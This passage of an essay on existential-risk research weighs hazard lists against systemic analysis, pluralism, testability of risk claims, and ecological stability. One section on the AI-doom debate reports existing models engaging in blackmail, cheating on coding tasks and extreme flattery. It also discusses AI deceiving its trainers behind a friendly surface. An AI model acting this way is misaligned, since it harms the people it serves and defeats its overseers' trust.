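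The survivors might also live in small groups with little contact. A group can become too small to sustain itself, and the minimum size could be larger than genetics alone suggests, since people need enough companions to hunt, farm and defend themselves. A catastrophe could therefore lead to extinction even if it left much of the Earth habitable. This part of the framework bears most directly on existential risk in Bostrom's sense, because it gives reasons why a collapse might be permanent, but it is also the most speculative. Arnscheidt and colleagues say that any reasoning about the world after a collapse is speculative, and that complete extinction would still be hard to bring about.

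### How much do lists miss?

Arnscheidt and colleagues prefer to speak of one overall risk with many contributors, rather than a list of "existential risks" or "global catastrophic risks". If risk includes vulnerability, a list of hazards alone is incomplete by definition, but that doesn't show that the estimates attached to it are wrong. Ord's 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war is the chance that such a war happens and leads to existential catastrophe, so it includes a judgement about how the world would cope. One could reach his figure by multiplying a 5% chance of a large nuclear war by a 2% chance that humanity never recovers from it. The 2% combines amplification, vulnerability and latent risk in a single number.

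A list of hazards obscures weaknesses that several of them share. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues reveal these weaknesses by sorting scenarios by the critical system affected, how the harm spreads, and how prevention fails. In an asteroid strike, for example, people fail to deflect the asteroid, dust spreads through the atmosphere, and the food system fails for lack of sunlight. A supervolcano or a nuclear war could block sunlight in much the same way. A list separates these three hazards into entries for different specialists, but a table of systems and ways of spreading groups them together, so someone considering how to grow food without much sunlight can count the benefit in all three cases.

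Avin and colleagues also use their table to look for dangers nobody has described, by asking whether an unfamiliar combination of system and spread could cause a catastrophe. None of the other frameworks has as direct a way to search for gaps. In practice, the method is limited because the table covers systems and ways of spreading but not failures of prevention, which would divide each scenario into too many smaller ones. A pandemic that starts with a laboratory accident, for instance, would need separate entries for careless staff, bad incentives and weak international inspection.

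A list of risks can include systemic dangers. *What could go wrong?* describes an exercise in which 32 scientists reduced 96 neglected issues to 15. The 15 included cascading failures in the food system, the destruction of major trade hubs and the declining ability of governments to respond to disasters. The weakness Arnscheidt and colleagues identify therefore applies to lists that treat their entries as separate. An analyst could correct some of it by adding entries and marking the connections between them.

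The claim that such lists miss *much* of the risk is still a prediction that a good assessment of shared weaknesses and interactions would substantially change the total or the ranking. Arnscheidt and colleagues do not estimate how much is missing. They say that their framework is not a complete causal model and that, even with all four parts, it does not easily represent hazards that move slowly or trigger each other. A researcher can use it to decide to look for amplification in the food system, but still has to find out how large a harvest failure would cause it, which governments would stop exporting, and how many people would go hungry as a result.

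## The case for using many methods at once

Hazard-by-hazard analysts can't show that their lists of hazards are complete, and systemic researchers can't yet say how much the lists leave out. Some people conclude that the field should support both approaches and several others. They call this pluralism, but they often use the word for three claims without distinguishing them. The claim about methods is that researchers should study existential risk with a variety of tools and starting assumptions. The claim about values is that people with different ideas of a good future should have a say in what counts as a catastrophe. The claim about power is that a few funders and universities shouldn't decide which work gets done.

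You can accept any of these claims and still reject systemic analysis. Ord already uses several methods, from astrophysics to personal judgement, while assessing most hazards separately. Someone who, like Kuhlemann, cares mainly about the people alive at the time could rank hazards by expected deaths. A panel of randomly chosen citizens could control all of the field's grants and fund only asteroid telescopes. Conversely, a funder who was sure that the risk comes from the global system could fund only systemic research.

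### Hot and cold searches

The philosopher Adrian Currie makes a detailed case for variety in methods in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019). He pictures researchers searching a landscape of possible answers. In a "cold" search, they try answers close to those they already find plausible, while in a "hot" search they jump to distant ones. Most people asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 say 9, which is a cold answer. But 11 also fits if the rule is 1 followed by the odd primes.

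Currie thinks modern scientists mostly search cold, staying close to established ideas, because they depend on their colleagues' approval for jobs and grants. Reviewers prefer projects with predictable results. The head of a large laboratory who pursues an odd idea also risks the careers of everyone who works there. Only 3–4% of British PhD students will get a permanent university post, so few of them can risk a reputation for eccentricity. This matters little when people know roughly where the answer lies, because a cold search is then more efficient.

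Existential risk researchers study events that have no precedent and systems whose parts nobody can isolate, and they aren't sure which dangers they have failed to think of. Currie compares the field with palaeontology and geology, whose practitioners can't rerun the past. He argues that they succeed as "methodological omnivores" who use whatever evidence and tools suit the case. He calls a science well-adapted when its incentives reward the kind of work its problem needs. For existential risk, that means rewarding "hotter", more exploratory searches.

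Even when each group in a field searches cold, staying close to its existing ideas, the field as a whole can search widely if the groups start far enough apart. So Currie's argument doesn't require a climate economist to become open-minded about cascades, as long as somebody else studies them.

Currie's definition measures how far researchers jump, though, and he admits that it doesn't clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. A field could therefore score well by using unreliable methods such as astrology. His comparison with palaeontology is also somewhat too favourable to existential risk research. One of his examples is a 2017 study that redrew the century-old division of dinosaurs into "bird-hipped" and "lizard-hipped" groups. Critics reanalysed the data and recovered the old family tree, but only with very weak support, so the question remains open. Both sides in that dispute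 could re-examine the same bones, whereas researchers who disagree about how civilisation might end can only study smaller disasters.

### Whose catastrophe, and whose money?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) make all three pluralist claims but put most weight on values and power. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the kind that favours a larger happy population) and strong longtermism. Strong longtermists think that, at least in some situations, we ought to choose whatever has the best effects on the far future. Cremer and Kemp find this combination in Bostrom's papers and Ord's book, though they present it as an ideal type that no single author has to match exactly.

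Cremer and Kemp think few people share these values. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes total utilitarianism. They also point out that on Bostrom's definition, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Ord's definition is vaguer about which futures are good. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its potential. Cremer and Kemp object that people can't tell what threatens their potential until they know what it is. They grant that this is much less of a problem for extinction, which almost everyone wants to avoid.

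They would therefore study how likely catastrophes and extinction are separately from the ethics of why extinction is bad and which societies are worth having. This separation would let a utilitarian and a Buddhist use the same pandemic model, and it would work equally well for a list of hazards and for a model of the global system. Somebody would still have to choose which catastrophes to study first, and that choice depends on values.

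Cremer and Kemp's complaint about power begins with funding. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had given about $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential, and $99 million for biosecurity. Most of the field worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. Cremer and Kemp worry that such a narrow group could recommend measures more harmful than the risks they are meant to reduce. Their example is Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance, in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones so that nobody could secretly build a civilisation-destroying weapon. Governments have often used emergencies to seize power, and they could use the threat of human extinction, the largest possible emergency, in the same way.

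Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to review the field's policy recommendations as a safeguard. They expect citizens to be cautious because citizens would bear the risk, and they cite surveys that found little public support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change. However, Currie reports Wiener's argument that experts tend to want more regulation to prevent very rare disasters than the public does, because most people find such events hard to imagine. Both may be right, since the surveys covered familiar dangers. An assembly might reject reckless policies but still overlook an unfamiliar threat.

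### Hedging the bet

In May 2023, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge organised a workshop on pluralism. Three months later, Futerman and 17 others published the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023), which supports pluralism about methods, values and power. The signatories argue that there is too little evidence to make a decisive case for any single approach, so the field should hedge by using several. They add that disagreement can lead to ideas nobody would have reached alone, that reducing risk takes broad political coalitions, and that nobody can be certain which ethical theory is right.

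Hedging across methods is sensible, but how much to hedge depends on how confident you are and how quickly extra researchers add less. Suppose a funder has 100 researchers to assign. She thinks there is a 70% chance that hazard-by-hazard analysis is the right approach and a 30% chance that systemic analysis is, and that work on the wrong one is worthless. If every extra researcher added as much as the last, she would maximise expected progress by assigning all 100 to hazards. Suppose instead that progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so doubling progress takes four times as many people. Her best split is then about 84 to 16. She would divide them equally only if she thought the two approaches equally likely to be right.

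So sparse evidence justifies giving the less favoured approach some funding, but not an equal share. A funder could hedge this way without changing much. Sparse evidence also doesn't help her decide which of the many other possible methods to fund.

The claim about discovery is harder to assess, because it concerns ideas that people would have had if the field had been different. In the discussion under the Statement, Futerman guessed that if people who worked on AI had talked more with people who worked on geoengineering, they would have considered pausing AI development much earlier. *Democratising Risk* gives this a little support. In 2021 Cremer and Kemp asked there why existential risk researchers were often willing to consider bans on dangerous biological research but rarely on advanced AI. Outsiders to the dominant approach did raise the question, but one case doesn't show how often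 this happens.

The argument from coalitions would hold even if evidence were plentiful. The signatories hope for "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people support the same action for different reasons. A general and a peace campaigner might both want a hotline between two nuclear powers. They would need each other's support even if one method of studying nuclear war had proved far better than the rest. The signatories admit that a broader field would take time and money, have more conflict and find it harder to agree on priorities.

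### What the formal results support

Cremer and Kemp also cite a mathematical result from Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a diverse group of problem-solvers can do better than a group whose members are individually more able. In Hong and Page's model, people take turns improving a solution, and the group gets stuck when none of them can improve it further. The most able individuals tend to think alike, so they get stuck in the same places. But everyone in the model can tell whether a new solution is better than the old one. Engineers testing bridge designs can more or less do this, but people comparing plans to prevent extinction can't, so the result supports Cremer and Kemp's conclusion much less than they suggest.

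A different result applies to forecasts. Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the forecasts − variance of the forecasts

Suppose two people forecast 2 and 10, and the true value is 5. Their errors are 3 and 5, so their squared errors are 9 and 25, which average 17. The average forecast is 6. Each person's forecast is 4 away from it, so the variance is 16. The theorem gives 17 − 16 = 1, which is the squared error of a forecast of 6.

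The theorem follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any set of forecasts, however poor. It implies that the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the forecasters' average squared error. A poor forecaster can also help. If two people forecast 7 and 8 and the truth is 5, a third who forecasts 0 is further off than either of them but brings the average to exactly 5.

Diversity can also make a group's forecast worse. If someone who forecasts 30 joins the original pair, the variance rises from 16 to about 139, but the average squared error rises from 17 to about 220, so the squared error of the group's forecast rises from 1 to 81. A newcomer helps only by pulling the average towards the truth. Systemic researchers would do that if hazard-by-hazard analysts consistently underestimated the risk, which is what the two sides disagree about. The theorem can't settle that disagreement,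 because applying it requires already knowing the true risk.

The theorem also applies only to numbers. In *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, Futerman favoured exercises such as ParEvo, in which experts write branching storylines about the future without attaching probabilities. A storyline may reveal a danger nobody had considered, but you can't average it with Ord's 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. The theorem therefore supports combining several people's estimates, which is much narrower than what the signatories want.

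Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) models scientists who choose repeatedly between two options, such as two medical treatments. They see their own results and those of some colleagues, then use whichever treatment looks better. If everyone sees all the results, a run of unlucky ones can lead the whole community to abandon the better treatment, and then no new results arrive to correct the mistake. Zollman found that communities that shared less information took longer to agree but were more often right, because some members kept trying the unpopular option. Stubborn initial beliefs had the same effect. But a community with both stubborn members and little communication could stay divided indefinitely, so the diversity needs to be temporary.

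Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later varied the settings of these models in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that sharing less information helps only when the problem is hard, with two nearly equal options, few scientists and small experiments. Existential risk research also has few researchers and very little data, but it has no repeated results about extinction, whereas Zollman's scientists keep getting results from the treatments they try. His models give some reason to keep an unpopular approach going for a while, but not indefinitely.

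### Objections to the Statement

Some of the best-received comments under the Statement were critical. One commenter, quinn, asked for "whitelists and blacklists" of which neglected approaches deserve another look and which should stay neglected. Another, Larks, described the field as overwhelmingly left-wing and asked how it might attract conservatives. John Halstead went further, arguing that if differences are a strength, the field should want more homophobes and more people who hope that China will invade Taiwan. Since the signatories don't want that, they need a criterion for which kinds of diversity to seek and how much is enough. Without one, they have said only that some kinds of diversity are good, which everybody already accepts.

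Halstead also suspected that the real aim was to turn effective altruism into one more left-wing environmental movement. Futerman denied it and pointed to the range of people who had signed. He thought the left–right axis was too crude, but agreed that the field should include people on the right, and suggested that someone develop an approach to existential risk based on the conservative thinker Edmund Burke. He would exclude racists, but admitted that the limits were hard to set, and asked why, on his own principles, the field should leave out people who expect God to bring about the apocalypse.

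His answer was that a more diverse community would work out its limits as it grew. This doesn't help much, because whoever joins first will influence where the limits go. One commenter, who described internal discussions at the Cambridge centre, warned that some unorthodox groups there were better at promoting themselves and crowded out the quieter ones. Futerman agreed that this was a danger and that he was rather loud himself. He hoped that spreading control over funding would help, and suggested, for example, that funders could enter every proposal above a certain standard into a lottery. Funders could at least try this, although people with different methods would first have to agree on the standard.

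Futerman conceded that the Statement was vague and called this a weakness. In its defence, he said that such a varied group could not have signed anything more specific, and that the signatories meant to start a debate about what pluralism requires. The Statement names neglected disciplines, including archaeology, anthropology and peace studies, but no particular method that researchers should adopt. When quinn pressed him, Futerman suggested that researchers could map cascades to find the best points at which to intervene, study how to weaken the organisations that create the most risk, or borrow ethnography from the social sciences. This fairly answers half of quinn's request, but Futerman still named nothing that the field should stop doing.

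### How would a pluralist field drop a method?

In his 2022 talk, Futerman wanted ideas about existential risk to "coexist rather than compete". He asked effective altruists to fund work even if they thought it was a dead end. He reasoned that people have so little evidence to correct their views that their assumptions largely decide which approach they favour. An open competition would therefore reward whichever approach the funders already liked.

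That is a reasonable worry, but approaches inevitably compete for money and researchers. A field that added methods and never dropped any would have less and less to spend on each. And if sparse evidence is enough to justify including a method, then even after a method had found nothing in twenty years, its advocates could ask for as much support as when it began, because the evidence would probably still be sparse.

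Cremer and Kemp are less permissive. They invite researchers to revise or abandon the techno-utopian approach, and they want the field to "converge on a trustworthy methodology". They also suggest a plausibility threshold, so that money doesn't go to far-fetched dangers, but it is hard to agree on where to set it. In 2021 they regarded the case for extinction from AI as speculative, and Halstead could say the same about a long chain of causes from a warmer climate to the end of civilisation, so each side could choose a threshold that ruled out the other's concerns.

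Currie's idea of a well-adapted science suggests a gentler rule. If incentives should suit what researchers currently know, the case for hot searches weakens as researchers learn more about the landscape. For example, a funder could support an unproven method for five years on condition that its users first write down what they expect to find. The funder could then compare the results with those of simpler methods, or ask rivals to design a test together, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration.

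Dropping a claim is easier than dropping a method, and Futerman's own research includes an example. He studies what would happen if a nuclear war interrupted solar geoengineering. Soot from the war would cool the planet while termination shock warmed it, and his early work suggested that the interruption might slightly moderate the war's effects. He took this as a warning against assuming that interacting hazards always make each other worse. One such correction is no reason to stop studying interactions, and it may even be a reason to trust the people who study them. But if a method's claims kept failing in this way, a funder could gradually cut its share of funding without having to prove the method worthless.

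## The objection that systemic claims cannot be tested

Several critics doubt that systemic analysis makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. If it doesn't, funders can't drop it because its predictions keep failing.

Martijn Klop raised this doubt in the comments under *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*. He endorsed Futerman's message but worried that it was an "applause light", a statement that wins approval because nobody would argue the opposite, in this case that complex things need no complex explanation. Klop wanted Futerman to show that a model from complexity science explains something otherwise unexplained or outperforms another model on some relevant measure. He suggested several kinds, including network models and agent-based models, which simulate many individuals who each follow simple rules.

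Another commenter, Naryan, replied that Klop was asking people to explain the unpredictable in predictable terms. When Naryan tried this, listeners heard only a description of a more accurate model and missed the deeper point. That may be true, but a sceptic can't check a point that is lost whenever someone states it precisely. Futerman's talk has the same problem, since he called the assumptions of the complex paradigm "somewhat axiomatic" and said he couldn't fully prove them because accepting them requires a change of worldview.

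Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made a related complaint in *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, a written dialogue with the researcher Nora Ammann. He called complex-systems thinking "usually a trap". He had more than once spent a long time working out what people in the field meant and concluded that they weren't really saying anything. He thinks a field makes progress when its members share a way of settling disputes, as mathematicians do with proofs, and he couldn't see how complexity researchers settled theirs. He also asked what the field had achieved.

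Ammann agreed that some of the work is hollow. She thought the better work does share a method, which is to apply mathematical tools from physics and network science to very different subjects. Economists, for example, can use these tools to drop the assumptions that everyone is rational and alike and that markets are in equilibrium. She believed such models had had some success with financial crises, but said she would need to read up on what exactly they had shown.

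Habryka then found a possible success himself in Wikipedia's article on complexity economics. It was the economic complexity index, which scores countries by how varied and rare their exports are. According to the article, the index predicts growth in income per person 5 to 20 times better than standard measures of governance, competitiveness or schooling. Habryka suspected a trick, perhaps that past growth would be a better predictor, but he searched for a rebuttal, found none, and decided there was probably something real in it. This is the kind of result Klop asked for, with a named model, named rivals and a score. But a model can predict economic growth well without showing how likely the world economy is to collapse.

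Ammann admitted that the field had fewer visible successes than she would have expected, and this lowered her opinion of it a little. She suggested that when an unorthodox idea works, mainstream researchers adopt it and people forget where it came from. This does happen, but it's a convenient excuse unless someone lists the ideas that were adopted.

### What would count against a theory?

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory is scientific only if it rules out some possible observation. He later contrasted Einstein's theory of gravity with the psychology of Alfred Adler. Einstein predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by a particular amount, and photographs of the 1919 eclipse could have shown that he was wrong. Adler explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. By his account, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown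 it needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who jumps in to save the child needs to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue. The theory fits both cases equally well, so neither is evidence for it.

A failed prediction rarely refutes a theory on its own, because the prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions. In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's laws implied it should be. Astronomers kept the laws and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit by replacing Newton's theory.

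Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, therefore called a research programme progressive if its new assumptions predict new facts and some of these predictions come true, as with Neptune. He called it degenerating if its supporters only explain away failures. Suppose a researcher predicts that closing a major shipping route will cause food shortages in the countries that depend on it. The route closes, there are no shortages, and she explains that these countries happened to have large grain stocks. Her explanation is respectable if she then predicts that countries with small stocks will run short next time, and they do. If she needs a new excuse after every closure, her programme is degenerating.

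Most claims about risk are probabilities, which no single outcome can contradict. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain isn't wrong if it rains. Such claims can still gain or lose support compared with a rival:

new odds = old odds × (probability of what happened on claim A ÷ its probability on claim B)

Suppose claim A puts the chance of a major food crisis at 20% a year and claim B puts it at 5%. The probability of ten years without a crisis is about 11% under claim A and 60% under claim B. If you initially thought the two claims equally likely, the odds after those ten years would favour B by more than 5 to 1. After a hundred years without a crisis, A would have almost no chance of being the right claim. If both claims gave 5%, counting crises would not help you choose between them, however long you waited.

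### How people make a claim untestable

People can word a systemic claim, usually without meaning to, so that no observation would count against it. The easiest way is to leave out a time limit, as in Manheim's prediction of eventual collapse, which gives no date.

A claim that gives no threshold is similarly hard to test. In his talk, Futerman said that nobody can know where feedbacks take over. He compared humanity to someone at the edge of a dark forest, who might be safe inside but would be wiser to stay out. On this view, planetary boundaries are useful even though their exact positions are somewhat arbitrary. Halstead thought they were completely arbitrary. He pointed out that several countries in Europe and Asia had destroyed their original ecosystems after taking up farming, without anything like a collapse of civilisation, and concluded that the proposed biodiversity boundary couldn't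 be real.

Halstead's example is good evidence against a boundary that marks where disaster begins, but Futerman meant a boundary that marks where people stop knowing they are safe. The example doesn't refute that kind of boundary, because it implies nothing about what happens on the other side. For the same reason, it isn't a prediction, though it might still be a sensible place to stop.

People can also count any crisis, or the lack of one, as confirmation. When the *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal, the disruption seemed to prove that world trade was fragile. If trade had hardly suffered, someone could have said that shipping companies had used up their spare capacity and that the next blockage would be worse. People could defend Manheim's argument that safety measures can make the eventual failure worse in the same way. If both rare and frequent failures can be signs of fragility, he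 can't measure fragility by counting failures and needs another measure, such as the number of independent backups.

Finally, people can treat unpredictability itself as evidence of danger. Futerman says he doesn't argue that complexity alone implies risk. But when Halstead admitted that the causal chains from climate change to war are hard to understand, Futerman asked how this could support Halstead's low estimate. He was right that it doesn't, but it doesn't support a high estimate either, because nobody can predict that an unpredictable cascade will end in catastrophe.

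Futerman wants stronger evidence for ruling out a danger than for calling it plausible, because he already gives most possible contributors to existential risk a low probability and would need a lot of evidence to lower his estimate further. That makes sense, but a plausible story shouldn't raise his estimate much either, because people can tell one about almost anything.

### Perrow and the accidents that had to happen

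Researchers who study industrial accidents have had much the same argument. In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators assumed it had closed, misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in technologies that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. A system has interactive complexity if small failures can combine in ways that its designers and operators didn't foresee. It has tight coupling if each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a failure in one department rarely disrupts the others.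 Perrow thought that a nuclear plant has both properties and will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which seemed to have both properties but had remarkably few serious accidents. They credited constant training, backups and a habit of reporting mistakes, and called these "high-reliability organisations". But Perrow could explain decades of safety by saying that the accident was still to come, and the Berkeley group could explain an accident by saying that the organisation had stopped being highly reliable, so the safety record could refute neither view.

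It was also hard to tell which accidents belonged to Perrow's theory. In *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001), Andrew Hopkins re-examined Perrow's main example and blamed bad management. A valve had stuck open in much the same way at a plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. A defender of Perrow could reply that complex organisations receive so many warnings that the important ones stand out only afterwards. This reply adds an auxiliary assumption, which by Lakatos's standard needs to predict something new.

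In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a better test by working out what each theory implied about near misses in the control of American nuclear weapons. If Perrow was right, there should have been many near misses, and some safety devices should have caused trouble themselves.

Sagan found many such cases. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a bear climbing the fence, mistook it for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases in the region. At one in Wisconsin, somebody had wired it wrongly, so it sounded the signal for fighters carrying nuclear weapons to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

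Sagan concluded that the record favoured Perrow's theory. Defenders of the rival theory could still point out that none of these incidents had led to an accidental nuclear explosion. The near misses didn't settle the question, but Sagan had found archival evidence on a point where the two theories' predictions differed.

### Do claims of fragility prove too much?

In the 2022 thread, Halstead tried to test systemic claims against the past. He argued that Futerman's reasoning "proves too much" because it would also lead to conclusions we know are false. If climate change is dangerous because moderate harms can cascade, then so are many other problems that do comparable economic damage. Halstead listed eleven, including badly priced water, immigration restrictions, poor monetary policy and the war on drugs. If each adds as much risk as Futerman attributes to climate change, doom is almost certain,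 and a world that fragile would probably never have reached its present level of technology.

Halstead put the risk from climate change, on Futerman's approach, at between 0.01 and 1 percentage point. Eleven more problems at the top of that range would add at most 11 points, or less if their effects overlap, which would be alarming but far from certain doom.

Halstead's argument from history is better. Storms, droughts and heatwaves happen all the time, and the world was less able to cope with them in 1980 than in 2022 because it was much poorer. Halstead asks why none of them started a global cascade then, or in the 1920s. Deaths from weather disasters have since fallen enormously, which Halstead takes as a sign that societies are becoming tougher.

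Futerman replied that the world has become less vulnerable in some ways but more connected in others. He argued that if the chance of such a cascade were only 5% a century, there would be no reason to expect one to have happened already, because the highly globalised economy is less than a century old.

The answer depends on how fragile the world is supposed to be. Suppose the globalised economy has existed for fifty years, and you began by thinking a given level of risk just as likely as no risk at all. Fifty years without a global cascade should change your mind as follows:

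| Claimed risk per century | Probability of 50 quiet years | Your belief in the claim, from a start of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95^0.5 ≈ 97.5% | 49.4% |
| 50% | 0.50^0.5 ≈ 71% | 41% |
| 99% | 0.01^0.5 = 10% | 9% |

So Halstead's argument seriously weakens the view that a global collapse is almost inevitable this century, but it barely weakens Futerman's. At a risk of 5% a century, about 5,800 years would have to pass without a collapse before the odds against his claim reached 20 to 1.

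The reply protects Futerman's claim, but if fifty quiet years barely count against the claim, they can't count for it either, and neither side can expect to learn much by waiting. Futerman would have to support the 5% with evidence about smaller events. One such piece of evidence, the fall in deaths from weather disasters, favours Halstead's view that societies now cope better with ordinary shocks. But it has little bearing on the large shocks that worry Arnscheidt and colleagues.

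In his last reply, Halstead asked for an example of a cascade that would lead to catastrophe. A worked example would have helped Futerman's case, because critics could have checked each link, including those from a bad harvest to an export ban or a riot.

### The same charge against arguments about AI

Futerman suspected Halstead of a double standard: setting a high bar for evidence about climate change but accepting much more speculative evidence, such as long-range forecasts, about AI and biotechnology. Halstead replied that half an hour of reading about gene synthesis is enough to see how biotechnology could cause a global catastrophe. He gave no such answer for AI, where other critics have made the same charge that Klop made against systems thinking.

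*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacks the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, an AI company whose work some critics say will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in whether the book is right.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't control which goals an AI acquires in training, and that an AI more powerful than humanity would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own strange goals. Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they want predictions about existing systems and call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". They point out that Yudkowsky and Soares treat an AI's friendliness as weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it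 to seem friendly. They say that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict how easy it would be to make language models behave well, and then said that their theory had always been compatible with this.

Yudkowsky and Soares list misbehaviour by existing AI models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery, and say that their theory of "alien drives" predicts it. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans do all these things too, so the behaviour fits a theory of human drives better. This objection is reasonable, but it undercuts their main charge that the theory can't be tested. If the behaviour of existing models can count against the theory, then the theory is testable and may be wrong.

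S.K.'s *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* replies line by line to an essay by Barnett and colleagues, who wrote that people rarely if ever catch AI models plotting to kill everyone. S.K. answers that no known model could yet take over or survive without humans, so none would gain anything by trying. S.K. also gives examples of behaviour that looks more alien than human, such as GPT-4o's preoccupation with spirals. The point about capability is plausible, but it means the absence of plots can't count for either side. The reply would be more useful if S.K. said how capable a model must be before its failure to plot counts against the theory. Futerman left out the same kind of threshold.

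Someone else defended the book in the comments on Barnett and colleagues' Effective Altruism Forum essay, arguing that logic is evidence too. On this view, if a person can already work out how a more capable AI might deceive its trainers, that is a reason to worry before any AI does it. Ord's supernova argument also concerns something nobody has witnessed, but the physics and chemistry behind it have passed many tests of their own, whereas Barnett and colleagues dispute the link between training methods and alien goals. An argument is therefore easier to test when it gives a chain of causes whose links people can check separately. Focusing on a single hazard doesn't guarantee such a chain, and someone who studies cascades through food and trade can offer one too.

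## Does interconnection make large failures more likely?

The main factual claim in the systemic case is that links between countries and industries protect people from small shocks but expose them to large ones. Researchers can't test this on the end of civilisation, but they have studied the question on a smaller scale in food webs, power grids and records of national crises.

As noted earlier, Arnscheidt and colleagues imagine tying a hundred ladders together. If each untied ladder has an independent 1% chance of falling in a given year, one falls each year on average, and the chance that all hundred fall in the same year is effectively zero. If the tied row has a 0.1% chance of falling each year, the average drops to a tenth of a ladder a year, but the chance of losing all hundred at once rises to 1 in 1,000.

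Tying the ladders together makes sense if you pay for each broken one, but not if you only need one ladder standing at any time. People who worry about permanent collapse are closer to the second case, because a region that escapes a disaster can help the others recover. The 0.1% is invented, though, and hardly anyone would mind if the tied row had a one-in-a-billion chance of falling. The comparison shows that accepting some risk of total failure to reduce individual failures can be a bad trade, but it doesn't show that the world's interconnections are a bad trade.

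Banks made this kind of bargain before the 2008 financial crisis. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, Haldane and May describe how elaborate financial instruments seemed to offer each institution good returns with minimal risk, while almost nobody considered how they might affect the stability of the whole system.

### May's limit on complexity

Robert May, the second of those authors, was an ecologist who had worked on the same problem decades earlier. Many ecologists assumed that forests and reefs were stable because they contained so many species. In 1972 May imagined a large system whose parts affect each other at random, and asked whether it would settle down again after a small disturbance. He found that it almost certainly will if

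σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly won't if the left-hand side is well above 1. The symbols mean:

- **S** is the number of parts, such as species.
- **C** is the connectance, the probability that any one part directly affects another.
- **σ** (sigma) is the standard deviation of the effects, which measures how strong they typically are. Their average is zero, because each is as likely to help as to harm.
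- **1** is the rate at which each part would recover if nothing else affected it.

If σ = 0.3 and C = 0.1, squaring both sides gives S < 1 ÷ (0.09 × 0.1), so the system can have about 111 parts before it becomes unstable. If C doubles to 0.2, the limit falls to about 55. If the effects become twice as strong instead, it falls to about 27.

The square root is there because helpful and harmful effects partly cancel. Each part receives about SC effects from the others, and their combined strength grows with the square root of SC, just as the distance from the start of a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps. When the combined effect is stronger than each part's own tendency to recover, a disturbance grows as it passes from part to part.

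May's result supports systemic analysis, because every part of his system is stable when left alone, and a researcher who studied the parts one at a time would find nothing wrong. But his condition shows only whether the system would recover from a small disturbance, not how large a disturbance it could withstand. An unstable system may also just fluctuate, or settle into another state that is no worse.

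### Real systems aren't random

More rabbits mean more foxes, and more foxes mean fewer rabbits, so a rise in either number tends to correct itself. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, calculated how much this affects stability. With σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1, May's random system can stay stable with up to about 40 species. If every interacting pair is a predator and its prey, the limit rises to about 300. If the species in each pair either help each other or harm each other, it falls to about 15. The three systems can have the same number of links with the same typical strength, and differ only in how the effects are paired.

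Some interactions in the global economy dampen changes, while others reinforce them. When bakers buy more wheat, the price rises and they then buy less, as in a predator-prey relationship. When one government bans food exports and a second follows, the second ban gives the first government another reason to keep its own. A count of trade links doesn't distinguish between these interactions, so it can't show on its own that the world is becoming less stable.

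Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, looked for May's effect in 116 food webs from seas, lakes and land around the world. They used existing models of who eats whom, and how much, built largely for managing fisheries. They found no relationship between stability and the number of species, connectance, or variation in interaction strength.

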